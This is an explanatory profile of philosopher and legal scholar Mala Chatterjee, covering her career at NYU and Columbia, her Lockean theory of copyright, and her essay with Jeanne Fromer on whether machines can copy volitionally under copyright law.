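# Mala Chatterjee: philosopher and legal scholar at Columbia Law School

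## Who is Mala Chatterjee, and what path led to Columbia Law School?

Mala Chatterjee, a philosopher and legal scholar, is an associate professor at Columbia Law School in New York. She writes mainly about intellectual property law, which gives people rights over creations such as books, songs and inventions, and about the philosophical ideas behind it. Her work includes a theory of copyright, an essay with Jeanne Fromer of New York University (NYU) on whether a machine can have the mental states that copyright law requires, and more recent papers on what the law should count as a person.

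Chatterjee draws on moral and political philosophy, as legal theorists have long done to work out why anyone should own anything. She also draws on a field less obviously related to copyright, philosophy of mind, which studies what mental states are, which things have them and where a mind ends.

Copyright protects works of authorship, such as novels, songs, films and software, chiefly by forbidding others to copy them. A patent, which lasts for a much shorter time, protects an invention, such as a drug or a machine, by forbidding others to make, use or sell it. In *Understanding Intellectual Property* (2024), Chatterjee treats this division as resting on the philosophical assumption that artistic works and inventions differ enough to need separate systems.

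Columbia Law School's *Law and Philosophy*, an introduction to Chatterjee's field for students, distinguishes general jurisprudence, the inquiry into what law is, from special jurisprudence, the philosophical analysis of particular bodies of law. Most of Chatterjee's published work is special jurisprudence, usually about copyright.

### Education

Chatterjee took a B.A. in Philosophy and Symbolic Systems at Stanford in 2014. Symbolic Systems is an undergraduate programme on minds and machines, founded in 1986, that draws on computer science, linguistics, mathematics, philosophy, psychology and statistics. Around the time she graduated, its majors studied programming, logic, the theory of computation, cognitive psychology, philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence. She therefore studied philosophy of mind before she studied law. A student with that background would be quicker than most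 to notice when a judge in a copyright case relies on an unstated theory of the mind.

Chatterjee went on to NYU for both a law degree and a doctorate in philosophy, which involve very different training. American law schools teach the J.D., the degree that leads to legal practice, largely through decided cases. Students learn to extract a rule from a judge's decision and argue about how far it reaches. Philosophy Ph.D. students take seminars and then write a long dissertation defending an original thesis. Applicants to NYU's combined program must now win separate admission to the law school and the graduate school, according to NYU School of Law's *JD/PhD and JD/MA Programs*. A doctoral student may finish the J.D. in five semesters instead of the usual six, but must spend all five in residence at the law school. NYU School of Law's *Dual Degree Programs* sets the minimum for both degrees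 at seven full-time semesters, though few students would finish a dissertation that quickly. These rules cover admission and timing, and students are largely left to connect the two subjects themselves.

Chatterjee earned her law degree first, graduating summa cum laude in 2018 and winning NYU's John Bruce Moore Award for law and philosophy the same year, according to Columbia Law School's biography of her, *Mala Chatterjee*. The *NYU Law Review* also published her student note that year. The note applied the philosophical notion of conceivability to a copyright rule about useful objects, the sort of rule that determines whether a lamp's design can count as art.

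Chatterjee received her doctorate in 2022. Her dissertation, *The Fruits of Authorship*, sets out a theory of copyright that she is now developing into a broader theory of authorship. Her advisers were Liam Murphy and Jeremy Waldron, who work on law and political philosophy, and Samuel Scheffler, a moral philosopher known for his work on how much people care about what happens after they die. Scheffler's influence is clear in a chapter she wrote for a volume in his honour, on how the law treats interests that survive a person's death.

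None of the three thesis supervisors is chiefly a philosopher of mind, so their supervision does not explain that side of her work. NYU's philosophers of mind did include David Chalmers. Chatterjee took an article by Chalmers and Andy Clark as her starting point when she spoke to Columbia's philosophers about minds and legal persons, an event listed in Columbia University's *Colloquium* (2026).

### From law student to law professor

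During law school, Chatterjee worked as a summer associate in the intellectual property groups of Durie Tangri in San Francisco and Davis Polk & Wardwell in New York. She did not go into practice afterwards. By May 2019 she held two fellowships, a visiting one at Yale's Information Society Project, which researches law and information technology, and another at NYU's Engelberg Center on Innovation Law and Policy. The date comes from Private Law Theory's *Mala Chatterjee on the Role of Volition in Copyright* (2019), a notice of a podcast interview. In the interview, Ipse Dixit's *Mala Chatterjee on the Role of Volition in Copyright*, Brian Frye, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, asked her about the essay with Fromer. The *Columbia Law Review* published the essay, her best-known work on machines and minds, later in 2019, three years before she finished her doctorate.

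Chatterjee clerked for Judge Robert D. Sack of the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, for the 2019–20 term. Clerks research a judge's cases and help draft opinions. Many American law professors have done the job, and it lets a theorist spend a year watching judges make doctrine under the pressure of a caseload. Sack was a good match for her because he wrote a standard treatise on defamation, and her subjects include speech and defamation.

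She then held a Furman Fellowship at NYU School of Law. The fellowship gives graduates time to research and write before they apply for teaching posts, which matters because law schools hire new professors largely on the strength of their articles. As a law student, she had been a Furman Academic Scholar, part of a separate NYU program for students who hope to become academics. Chatterjee was still a Furman Fellow and finishing her Ph.D. when Columbia Law School announced in 2022 that she would join as an associate professor on 1 July.

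Chatterjee held all of these fellowships at NYU or Yale. Unlike Ashraf Ahmed and Thomas P. Schmidt, two others in the same group of new professors, she had not held one of Columbia's own academic fellowships. She has since joined the faculty committee on academic fellows, according to Columbia Law School's *2025-2026 Faculty Leadership and Committees*. Her title has been Associate Professor of Law since 2022. She appears in the faculty directory that Columbia Law School (2026) issued for the autumn, and the school's course listings for spring 2027 give the same rank.

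### Courses

When Columbia appointed Chatterjee, it announced that she planned to teach Torts, as well as courses on intellectual property and on law and philosophy. Torts is the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence, battery and defamation, for which an injured person can sue, and American law students normally take it in their first year. In autumn 2025, 100 students were enrolled in L6118, a four-point lecture course of hers. The registrar's entry has no title, but the course was very probably Torts, because its size and format fit a required first-year course and Torts is the only such course she is known to have planned to teach.

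Her upper-level classes are much smaller. Law and Philosophy, a three-point lecture course, had 24 students in spring 2026, according to Columbia University. The next offering, described in Columbia Law School's *Law and Philosophy*, covers the philosophical debates behind property, contract, tort, free speech, intellectual property and criminal law, and ends with distributive justice, the question of who should have how much. Students take a final exam, and participation in discussion counts toward their grade.

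The Columbia Law School seminar *S. Intellectual Property Theory* is closest to her own research. Columbia University recorded ten students in it in spring 2026. Its topics follow a philosopher's order, beginning with what intellectual property is and what could justify it, then turning to how strong the rights should be, how long they should last and what a court should do when someone violates them.

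In spring 2025, Chatterjee taught a seminar covering philosophy of mind and personal identity with Akeel Bilgrami and Carol Rovane, both professors in Columbia's philosophy department. Columbia Law School listed it as a new course, *S. Special Topics in Philosophy*. Law students needed permission to enroll and first had to describe their background in philosophy. The topics on personal identity over time included whether it is still fair to punish someone who has changed a great deal in the thirty years since the offense, and whether such change is a reason to have statutes of limitations. They also included whether someone may sign a directive that binds a future self who no longer agrees with it. The seminar also covered "pre-punishment", the question of whether it could ever be just to punish a person for a crime not yet committed.

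Another part of the seminar covered self-knowledge, privacy and prediction. Chatterjee is working on a related paper about what is bad about perfect prediction with Erick Sam, a law professor at Utah. The seminar then turned to theories of the self and the problems they raise for law: how to think about corporations and other groups, people who have died, and AI. This is the only one of her upper-level courses whose description mentions AI, which comes last in a list of doubtful candidates for legal standing. Chatterjee and her colleagues evidently treated the legal status of AI as one case of an older problem about personhood.

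### Colleagues and institutions

Several of the people around Chatterjee at Columbia were already her colleagues before she arrived. Jeremy Sheff, faculty director of the intellectual property law centre at St. John's University, had started the New York City Intellectual Property Law and Philosophy Workshop, where scholars who apply philosophical methods to intellectual property could present papers for criticism. The presenters at the first two sessions, in December 2021 and May 2022, were Sheff, Courtney Cox of Fordham, Shyamkrishna Balganesh of Columbia and Chatterjee, who was still a fellow. Their papers ranged from the justification of trademark protection to how a judge should decide a case when unsure which moral principles are right. Chatterjee presented an article on John Locke's theory of property and its bearing on copyright.

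Balganesh moved to Columbia from the University of Pennsylvania in 2021, a year before Chatterjee joined, and writes on copyright and its relation to the rest of private law. He and Chatterjee are editing a *Research Handbook on Intellectual Property and Legal Philosophy*, which Balganesh (2025) lists as forthcoming from Elgar in 2026. He is also an editor, with Poorna Mysoor and Henry Smith, of a Cambridge volume on intellectual property and private law. This appears to be the book for which Chatterjee has written a chapter on theories that ground an author's rights in the author's personality.

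Balganesh directs Columbia's Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts with Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar whom the centre describes as a staunch defender of authors' rights. The centre runs courses, seminars and events on copyright, trademarks and media regulation. Its *Faculty and Staff* page lists Chatterjee among the faculty. Ginsburg and Balganesh are useful colleagues for someone writing a theory of what authors are owed, because they know the case law in more detail than most philosophers.

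Chatterjee directs Columbia's Law and Philosophy Program with Ashraf Ahmed, according to Columbia Law School's *Law and Philosophy Workshop* (2025). Ahmed, a political theorist who works on constitutional law, started as an associate professor on the same day in 2022 as Chatterjee. The programme holds an annual conference on legal theory and a workshop where visitors discuss unfinished papers, which the audience can request in advance. The school's schedule for the past two years includes Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham, Brian Leiter of Chicago and, in January 2026, Chatterjee's old adviser Scheffler. Cox, from the New York workshop, came in February 2025. Erick Sam is one of the programme's affiliated scholars.

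The programme's stated fields include philosophy of mind, epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and ethics, but its guests have mostly been legal, moral and political philosophers. Chatterjee has contact with the rest of the discipline through the philosophy department, where Columbia University's *Full-Time Faculty* lists her as an affiliate. Bilgrami and Rovane are full members of the department.

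### Writing for a wider public

Chatterjee also wants to write outside the law reviews. The Columbia philosophy department's biography, *Mala Chatterjee*, mentions public, literary and creative work, and a particular love of science fiction as a way of doing philosophy. The clearest published statement of this ambition is an essay in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, a newspaper for American academics. Columbia Law School's *There Is More Than Is Dreamt of in Our Academic Philosophy* (2024) dates the essay to 19 September. The essay reviews *All Things Are Too Small*, a book of essays by the critic Becca Rothfeld, and turns into a complaint about academic philosophy.

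Chatterjee criticizes analytic philosophy but does not reject it. This style, dominant in English-speaking departments, prizes explicit argument and careful definition. In passages that Daily Nous' *What Aren't We Philosophizing About, But Should?* reproduced for professional philosophers, she calls herself "as devoted a believer as any" in the method, and she values its precision about what follows from what. She objects that philosophers have let a strict method narrow the questions they count as philosophical, the materials they are willing to discuss and the forms in which they are willing to write. She thinks this happens because it is easier to work out what follows from clear propositions than from a painting or a life, so philosophers keep to propositions and to conversations that other philosophers have already begun. She cites Rothfeld's essays, which move from horror films to consent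 and from tidying manuals to the nature of desire, as evidence that one can do otherwise.

Many readers who replied on Daily Nous disagreed. One argued that analytic philosophy is a method with no subject matter of its own, so any narrowness must come from the class and culture of its practitioners. Nicolas Delon replied that analytic philosophers had already worked on the topics Chatterjee gave as examples, and another reader pointed to three book series on philosophy and popular culture, which total more than 150 volumes. Eric Steinhart sided with her, noting that the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the discipline's standard reference work, had only three general articles on music and none on magic or astrology.

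Delon's reply seriously weakens the charge about subject matter but does much less to answer the charge about form, because a discipline can publish work on horror films and still require every contribution to be a journal article answering other journal articles. One commenter made a similar point, blaming the academic incentive to produce many short papers that "contribute to a conversation".

The bluntest response was that people who want philosophers to write about something should write about it themselves, and do it well. Chatterjee had arguably already started. By 2024 she had been writing for six years about copyright doctrine, a subject most philosophers of mind would not think to take up, but she had done so mostly in the footnoted form that law reviews require.

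## What does Chatterjee think copyright protects, and why?

Chatterjee thinks copyright protects an author's own expression, and that authors have a claim to this protection because they made the expression by their labour. She thinks this claim supports a much narrower copyright than American law now grants. She developed this position between 2018 and 2023, starting from a small puzzle about useful objects.

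### Sculpted lamps and cheerleading uniforms

American copyright covers sculpture and graphic design, but many sculpted or decorated objects are also useful. Under the useful articles doctrine, copyright covers the design of a functional object only to the extent that its artistic features are separable from its "utilitarian aspects". Without this rule, designers could get what scholars call backdoor patents. They would hold a monopoly on a useful shape for the author's life plus seventy years, instead of a patent's twenty, without having to show that the shape was new or inventive.

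Some ornaments can be unscrewed, but when a feature does not come off, courts have to decide whether it is "conceptually" separable. By 2015, one appeals court could list nine tests for this. *Conceptual Separability as Conceivability* (Chatterjee 2018) proposed another, borrowed from metaphysics. Philosophers often decide whether a property is necessary to a thing by trying to conceive of the thing without it. For example, we can picture a red square as blue, so its redness is not necessary to it, but we cannot picture it as round. One of Chatterjee's examples, from the philosophy of mind, is that nobody can conceive of having a pain without feeling it. She cites Chalmers on conceivability.

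Under Chatterjee's test, a judge imagines the object with the design element replaced by the closest uncreative alternative, holding the laws of nature fixed. If the object would work exactly as the real one does, copyright can protect the element. Suppose a lamp's base is a sculpted dancer. The judge imagines a plain column of the same height and weight in its place. The lamp would stand and give light as before, so copyright can protect the dancer. The judge needs a substitute because a lamp with no base would fall over, which would wrongly suggest that the sculpture was functional. If the dancer's polished skirt also reflected light onto the desk, the column would do the job less well, and copyright could not protect the skirt. Copyright can protect a camouflage pattern on a handbag, where it is decoration, but not on a uniform, where it conceals a soldier.

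In *Star Athletica* (2017), the Supreme Court allowed copyright in the stripes and chevrons on cheerleading uniforms. The Court asked whether a design feature would qualify as a work of art if imagined apart from the object. Chatterjee objects that a feature can be art and still serve a practical function. She would have denied protection because the designs identify the wearers as cheerleaders from one squad, which a plain white skirt and top would not do.

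Her answer depends heavily on what counts as a uniform's function. If making an impression on spectators counts, paintings begin to look functional too, and she concedes in a footnote that this criticism might be right. She replies that every rival test also needs an account of function. That is true, but it means the conceivability test resolves less than it first appears to.

### Locke's theory, and why it suits books better than land

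The doctrine about useful objects limits what copyright covers. Chatterjee draws on John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, to address the separate question of why anyone should have an exclusive right in a creation.

Locke holds that the earth originally belongs to everyone in common, for their support and comfort. Two people cannot eat the same apple, however, so common things are useless unless individuals can come to own them. Unlike the earth, each person's body belongs to that person alone, and therefore so does their labour. People who pick apples mix their labour with them, and so gain a right to exclude others from them. But they must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition known as the Lockean proviso, and must not take so much that it spoils.

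Most philosophers find Locke's theory implausible for physical property. Chatterjee agrees, but *Lockean Copyright versus Lockean Property* (2020) argues that it fares better with copyright. One of the most damaging objections to the theory as applied to physical property concerns the "first laborer". Suppose one person builds a chair and another turns it into a table. Both have laboured, but making the table destroys the chair, so the law cannot give each of them exclusive rights in what they made. Locke's theory favours whoever laboured first, which is often a matter of luck.

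Authors need not come into conflict in this way. A parodist who reworks a song leaves the original intact, and the law can give each author a right in their own contribution. The objection therefore depends on what economists call rivalry, a feature of physical things where one person's use prevents another's. Copyright avoids the objection only if the law leaves later authors free to build on earlier authors' work. But American law gives copyright owners the right to control derivative works, such as translations and film versions. Chatterjee concludes that a consistent Lockean would abolish that right.

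In another classic objection, Robert Nozick asked whether pouring his tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just lose him the juice. Chatterjee's later account of authorship suggests an answer for novels but not for land. Unlike a field, a novel doesn't exist before someone works on it, so there is nothing for the author's labour to be lost in.

### Does copyright take anything from everyone else?

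In a 2001 essay, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin made a different argument against Lockean defenses of intellectual property. Locke allowed people to take things out of common ownership only because nobody could use them otherwise. But any number of people can read a poem or follow a method at the same time, so she argued that private ownership of them is unnecessary and Locke's theory doesn't justify it.

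Chatterjee (2022), in *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons*, replies that copyright takes nothing out of the commons. She accepts that there is an intellectual commons of ideas, words and expressive elements from which authors compose. But copyright leaves ideas, facts and stock elements free for all. It also allows a defence of independent creation, so an author who produces the same work without copying may publish it and hold a separate copyright. In a 1936 case, Judge Learned Hand imagined a man who had never come across Keats's ode on a Grecian urn and composed it anew "by some magic". He would be an author, and others could not copy his poem, though they could still copy Keats's. The first author therefore owns the words only as they appear in that author's own work.

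Patent law has no such defence. An engineer who independently arrives at a patented invention still needs permission to use it. Chatterjee therefore thinks Shiffrin is right about patents but wrong about copyright. A patent also denies the second inventor any reward for labour that may have equalled the first inventor's. As Nozick noticed, it can leave the second inventor worse off than if the first had never existed.

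Shiffrin anticipated part of this reply. She argued that even if a work was never in the commons, it should join the commons when it is created, as a sign of people's equal standing. She compared authors who publish to someone who cuts off their hair, throws it onto a beach, and has no obvious right to stop passers-by from touching it. Chatterjee answers that treating people as equals does not mean giving everyone the same claims. Someone who promises to water one friend's plants does not thereby owe the same to everybody. Likewise, an author can have a claim to a work that the public lacks, because the author made it.

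This is a good answer to the argument from equality, but it assumes that making something gives a person a special claim to it even when nobody needs exclusive use, which is what Shiffrin doubts. Chatterjee concedes something to the hair example, because she thinks the author's case for controlling a work weakens once it has spread widely and other people have built on it.

### What would have to change

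If copyright is legitimate because it leaves the commons alone, then the law has to protect independent creators in practice. Chatterjee thinks courts infer copying too easily when the earlier work is popular. A jury found that Michael Bolton had infringed a 1964 Isley Brothers song, largely because he could have heard it on the radio as a teenager, about twenty-five years before he wrote his own song. The courts also held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". Chatterjee would rather ask whether the later author intentionally took from the earlier work. Infringement would then depend partly on the defendant's state of mind, and subconscious copying might no longer infringe. This would protect musicians who didn't realize they were copying, but the songwriters they copied could lose their claims.

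Her next proposals follow from how culture grows, and they could leave authors with less control as their works become more influential. The style of space station in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* was new when he made the film but has since become part of the genre. Chatterjee argues that such elements should lose protection once they become standard. In *Oracle v. Google* (2014), a federal appeals court looked instead at the circumstances in which the programmers first wrote the disputed code. She also draws on her adviser Waldron's comparison with trademarks, which lose protection when a brand name becomes the ordinary word for a product. Similarly, a whole work might become so much a part of common culture that its copyright should end early.

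Chatterjee also wants to give later authors a consistent fair use defence when they transform earlier expression into something of their own. She would end the rule that denies unauthorized adapters copyright even in the parts they added. American courts tend to treat copyright as protection for income, but Chatterjee thinks a Lockean right would also let people keep their diaries, letters and intimate photographs from publication, even if they never meant to sell them.

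### Two poets and two engineers

Copyright and patent law treat independent creation differently, which Chatterjee explains in *Understanding Intellectual Property*, published in a 2023 journal volume, through individuation, or what makes a work or invention one particular thing. If two poets who have never met write the same fourteen lines, each holds a copyright and neither infringes. On Chatterjee's account, they have written two poems that match word for word, because the author's identity is part of what makes a poem the poem it is. She thinks an invention is individuated by its structure alone, so two engineers who independently build the same pump have come up with the same invention, and whichever of them holds the patent can stop the other from using it.

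This is because what an artistic work expresses depends partly on who its author is. Chatterjee compares two people who each say "I am happy", using the same words to make claims about different people. A pile of apples doesn't depend on its gatherer in this way, since anyone could have gathered the same apples. She finds support in Jerrold Levinson's view that a piece of music depends on its composer for its identity, and in philosophers who hold that a fictional character could have come only from its actual author. An invention is more like a tool, which works the same way whoever thought of it. The article opens with the remark that there would be no *Hamlet* if Shakespeare had died as a child, but there would still be calculus if Newton had.

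The comparison with "I am happy" does not show that the thesis holds for the many poems that contain no "I". Two people who say that snow is white perform separate acts, but they seem to say the same thing. Chatterjee also builds her theory to explain the different treatment of independent creation, so its fit with that rule is weak evidence for it. Its fit with other rules is better evidence. For example, copyright requires originality but not novelty, while a patent requires novelty. That makes sense if a second identical poem is a new work but a second identical pump is not a new invention.

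Individuation explains how one patent can cover both pumps, but it doesn't show that the first engineer should own the invention alone, because the two engineers could share it. A defense of patent law's harsher rule still needs another argument.

Chatterjee's chapter for the Cambridge volume poses a dilemma for personality-based theories, though her own view may sound like one of them because it ties a work so closely to its author. Tushnet (2024), in *Reading list*, recommended the chapter as "short and thought-provoking".

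### How the dissertation joins the arguments

*The Fruits of Authorship* connects the account of expression to the argument from Locke. Chatterjee first examines how expressive works differ from physical objects and inventions, and then what authors' rights give to authors and take from others. Because others can transform expression without destroying it, the law can recognize each author's labour without sacrificing anyone else's. She then argues that Locke's theory justifies authors' rights, though not physical property, and sketches a copyright system that fits this justification.

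Chatterjee concludes in part that if authors' rights are morally defensible at all, Locke offers their best defence. The 2022 article had left open whether there is a Lockean right to all intellectual property, to none of it, or to copyrights alone. In the dissertation, she defends a Lockean right to copyrights alone.

### The incentive theory and other critics

In *Finding a Foundation*, Hick (2009) identifies two dominant American views of copyright, as a natural right and as an instrumental one. Most American scholars now hold an instrumental view known as the incentive theory. A novel may take years to write but can be copied for almost nothing, so without exclusive rights a copier could undersell the author, and fewer people would write novels. Supporters point to the Constitution, which lets Congress grant these rights in order "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". On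 this view, authors have no prior moral claim, and the law should give them whatever protection does the public the most good.

Chatterjee can accept that copyright encourages people to create. If it leads to works that would not otherwise exist, it enlarges the commons, which also fits her Lockean argument. Whether it does is an empirical question, and some scholars argue that certain industries produce plenty of new work without it. Her theory also explains why a person who never meant to publish a diary should be able to keep it private, which the incentive theory explains poorly.

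The incentive theory better explains why copyright, unlike patent law, has a defence for independent creation. Two novelists almost never write the same novel by chance, so a defence for those who do hardly reduces novelists' earnings. Engineers working on the same problem often reach the same solution, so a defence for them could make research less profitable. But several scholars have argued on utilitarian grounds that patent law should adopt the defence too, so the theory does not clearly settle which rule is right.

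Mark Lemley, a leading defender of the incentive theory, has called the turn to moral arguments "faith-based" intellectual property and a retreat from evidence. Chatterjee cites this criticism and refers readers to her dissertation for the case against a purely economic reading of American law. Lemley is right that no study of book sales could refute a Lockean theory of copyright. But the incentive theory also rests on a moral premise that such a study couldn't establish, that copyright should serve the public's welfare.

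Chatterjee also disagrees with people who take Locke seriously. Gordon, a legal scholar who defends a limited Lockean right, argues that labour cannot earn anyone a right to impair other people's access to the commons, and she relies on Locke's proviso to limit copyright. Chatterjee wants similar limits but thinks the proviso is the wrong basis for them, because it governs how much people may take from the commons and a proper copyright takes nothing. Her approach also avoids the long dispute over what "enough, and as good" means.

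Law & Liberty's *As Newton Meets the A-Bomb, So Locke Meets Copyright* makes the more basic objection that Locke's theory of property suits tangible things, as Newton's physics suits bridges, but that copyright is only a privilege granted by the state. Chatterjee holds nearly the reverse, that the theory fails for tangible things and succeeds for copyright. She admits that Locke probably did not intend this. In 1694 he objected to exclusive rights in books that had been in print for fifty years.

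The critic still has a point about the details. Locke's theory doesn't set a specific copyright term, and Chatterjee doesn't explain how a court would tell whether a work had become part of common culture. Legislators would have to settle these questions largely on other grounds.

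## Can a machine act by choice in the eyes of copyright law?

Before Chatterjee proposed in 2022 that infringement should depend partly on what the defendant intended, she had written about the mind's role in copyright with Jeanne Fromer, an intellectual property scholar. Their essay, *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (2019), appeared in a Columbia Law Review issue with many essays on AI and the law. In it, they ask whether a machine can copy something by choice, in whatever sense copyright law requires. Courts had mostly assumed that it cannot. Chatterjee and Fromer think this assumption was too hasty, and that some machines might meet the requirement without being conscious.

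### The employee and the machine

Volition is the mental state that causes a willed action, such as reaching for the start button of a photocopier. A reflex, such as a knee jerking under a doctor's hammer, involves no volition. Copyright infringement is a strict liability offence, so ignorance and good faith are no defence, but the defendant must still have acted. The volitional act requirement adds that a direct infringer must have willed the particular act of copying. A company does not meet that condition just by choosing to build or run a machine that makes copies.

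American courts treated machines as a special case long before computers. In 1908, the Supreme Court held that the perforated roll inside a player piano was not a copy of the song, because people could not read it. The next year, Congress gave copyright owners control over these mechanical reproductions.

The volitional act requirement dates from *Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former minister of the Church of Scientology, had posted church texts to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. An internet provider, Netcom, had computers that automatically copied his messages, as they copied everyone's, and the church sued both Erlich and Netcom. A federal court in California refused to hold Netcom directly liable, as an infringer in its own right. The court required "some element of volition or causation", which it found lacking when someone else had merely used Netcom's system to make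 copies.

In *Cartoon Network* (2008), a cable company let customers record television programmes on equipment at its own premises. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the customers, not the company, made the recordings. It contrasted a human employee, who operates the equipment "volitionally" when a customer asks for a copy, with a machine, which "automatically obeys commands". On this reasoning, the company would be directly liable for the employee's copy but not for the machine's, even if the customer asked for and received the same thing.

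Chatterjee and Fromer show what is odd about the Second Circuit's reasoning by imagining an internet in which people replace the computers, copying each message and passing it on towards its destination. This internet would be slower but would otherwise work exactly as the real one does. Yet the court's reasoning implies that every person in it would be copying volitionally, while the computers in the real internet never do.

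An earlier case fits the contrast less well. In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), employees glanced at property photographs that users had uploaded and clicked to accept them. Another federal appeals court still found no volition on the company's part because the glance was so cursory. Chatterjee and Fromer mention this only in a footnote, though it arguably helps them, since the court considered how the employees reviewed the photographs and did not treat their being human as decisive.

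### Two descriptions of a pain

Chatterjee and Fromer use philosophy of mind to explain why replacing people with machines might make no legal difference. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English and a supply of Chinese characters he cannot read. People outside send in questions in Chinese. Searle finds the matching shapes in the book and sends back the characters it prescribes. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he does not understand them. A computer also handles symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Daniel Dennett and others replied that the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the man inside does not. Some philosophers think that a program simulating a brain in full detail would be conscious.

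Chatterjee and Fromer do not need to settle this dispute, because Searle and most of his critics agree that a machine could in principle do what a mind does. They take the distinction they need from Chalmers, whom Chatterjee had cited in her student note. A mental state has functional properties, which concern what causes it and what behaviour it produces, and conscious properties, which concern how it feels. Pain typically results from damage to the body and makes people say "ow" and pull away. It also hurts. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a being whose states have all the functional properties of ours and who feels nothing. (The essay sets aside intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, although that might matter to the law too.)

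The two sets of properties nearly always occur together in people, so judges who wrote about volition, knowledge or intent never had to say which set they meant. They may have to specify this in cases about machines.

### Which properties matter for copyright?

Chatterjee and Fromer think the answer depends on the rule's purpose and may differ between areas of law. On the incentive theory, liability exists to discourage copying that would reduce authors' earnings. Whether it does so depends on how copiers respond to the threat of liability, and their feelings seem irrelevant to that purpose.

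Chatterjee and Fromer point out that philosophers dispute whether moral responsibility requires consciousness, so holding an unconscious machine responsible is not clearly wrong. They add that the machine itself is not being sued. An employer is liable when an employee infringes at work, and they would treat a suitable machine the same way, as an agent in the legal sense, so that its copying counts as the company's own. This would be valuable to copyright owners because the users who request copies often cannot pay damages.

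Chatterjee and Fromer's other argument comes from subconscious copying, the rule under which Michael Bolton lost to the Isley Brothers. If a songwriter can infringe without being aware of copying, they argue, there seems to be no reason to suppose that awareness of any kind matters. They admit that this conflates two senses of consciousness, and the two differ greatly. Bolton may not have known where his tune came from, but he was conscious when he wrote it. His case shows that infringers need not know they are copying, not that they need have no experience at all. Chatterjee and Fromer already had doubts about the rule in 2019. If courts dropped it, they would be left with the argument from purpose, which is the stronger of the two.

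A machine still needs the right functional properties. To identify them, Chatterjee and Fromer consider an employee who makes photocopies, who has the whole range of human abilities but uses few of them on the job. They suggest that the relevant ability, functional volition, is the ability to consider whether the material is the kind of thing copyright covers and to decline to copy it. An ordinary photocopier lacks this ability because it copies whatever is on the glass. A more sophisticated computer could have it, and they thought that song-fetching bots and art-generating software might readily have it.

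Bolton's case also poses a problem for this account. Chatterjee and Fromer suggest that the volitional act requirement exists to ensure that people have a chance to pause before they become liable. A songwriter who does not realize he is copying never gets that chance, but courts still hold him liable.

The essay also considers a stricter test, which would require a machine to judge whether a particular copy was likely to be fair use. Chatterjee and Fromer concluded that such a machine was far off, and they cite the law professor Dan Burk, who doubted that algorithms could make such context-dependent decisions. It no longer seems far off, because a large language model in 2026 can recognize a passage as newspaper prose, apply the fair use factors one by one to a user's request and refuse it. Its conclusion might not match a court's, but lawyers' conclusions often don't either. The stricter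 test was always hard to reconcile with the essay's method, because few copy shop employees could tell a customer whether a court would find the copying fair. Chatterjee and Fromer leave the choice of test to others.

### Volition or causation

When Chatterjee and Fromer quote the key sentence of *Netcom*, they replace the words "or causation" with an ellipsis. Much of the case against their reading rests on those words. In *BWP v. Polyvore* (2019), Judge Jon Newman argued that "volition" in copyright is only another name for causation in tort law. An injury has many necessary causes, and tort lawyers call those that justify holding someone responsible "proximate causes". Judge John Walker, who had written the *Cartoon Network* opinion, insisted in the same case that the two are different. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had already adopted the causal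 reading in 2017.

If Newman is right, the requirement does not concern a mental state, so it does not matter whether a machine can have one. Chatterjee and Fromer reply in a footnote that the two readings are equivalent. They argue that deciding whether a company's action was the proximate cause requires knowing what counts as the company's action, which depends on volition. The reply is ingenious but does not quite work. The company acted volitionally when it built its system and switched it on, so a court can ask whether that act was the proximate cause of a copy without considering the machine's capacities.

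Clarida (2025) develops the causal reading in *Looking for "the Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, arguing that a viewer who chooses what to record acts independently of the cable company and so breaks the causal chain leading back to it. A subordinate who copies on the boss's orders does not act independently. Clarida is therefore scathing about *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022), where a businessman had told his chief technology officer which bootleg concert films to put on sale. The Second Circuit held that the businessman was not directly liable because he had not pressed the button himself.

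Clarida fears that AI companies will soon say that the AI pressed the button, leaving infringements with no direct infringer. Chatterjee and Fromer would answer that the AI's act can count as the company's. Clarida would rather avoid asking whether an AI has volition, noting that people who keep wild animals are liable for the harm the animals do, and that courts have never asked whether a wild animal had volition. Ayres and Balkin (2024) also propose an approach that doesn't depend on the machine's mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, they hold that present AI systems lack intentions like ours, and recommend objective standards of conduct so that people cannot escape liability by using AI.

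Justice Antonin Scalia used the volition requirement for a different purpose in his dissent in *Aereo* (2014), a case about streaming broadcast television. He used it to separate direct from secondary liability, which usually depends on whether the defendant or the customer selects the content. The majority never mentioned volition. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) also uses volition to distinguish direct infringers from indirect ones. Part of Scalia's reasoning fits Chatterjee and Fromer's view. He excused internet providers because their systems are "totally indifferent to the material's content", which is hardly true of a language model. But when a user asks for a particular article, the user has selected it, even if the system could have refused to fetch it. Scalia's test and theirs can therefore give opposite results whenever a user asks a capable machine for something specific.

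### Would companies build simpler machines?

Chatterjee and Fromer worry that if a machine's ability to decline creates liability, a company might do better to leave it out. A firm that added a filter to block copyrighted articles could become directly liable for whatever got through, while a competitor with no filter would not. The court in *LoopNet* seems to have wanted to avoid this perverse result, since it thought screening furthered the aims of copyright. Chatterjee and Fromer ask whether the law should require companies to use machines with functional volition, or whether machines should flag material for a human to review, though human review would undo much of the point of automation. They also ask whether the volitional act requirement is a good rule.

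The worry has lost some of its force since 2019. A bot that fetches songs doesn't need to understand what it fetches, but a model that can summarize a newspaper article can generally also recognize it as one. A company could hardly remove the ability to assess material and keep the product. It could still remove the ability to refuse, and here the causal reading has an advantage, because a jury asking about causes could count a filter in the developer's favour. Goranin (2025), in *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, treats the requirement as one of proximate cause, proposes a jury instruction and considers how developers' precautions should bear on the requirement.

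### "The user presses the button"

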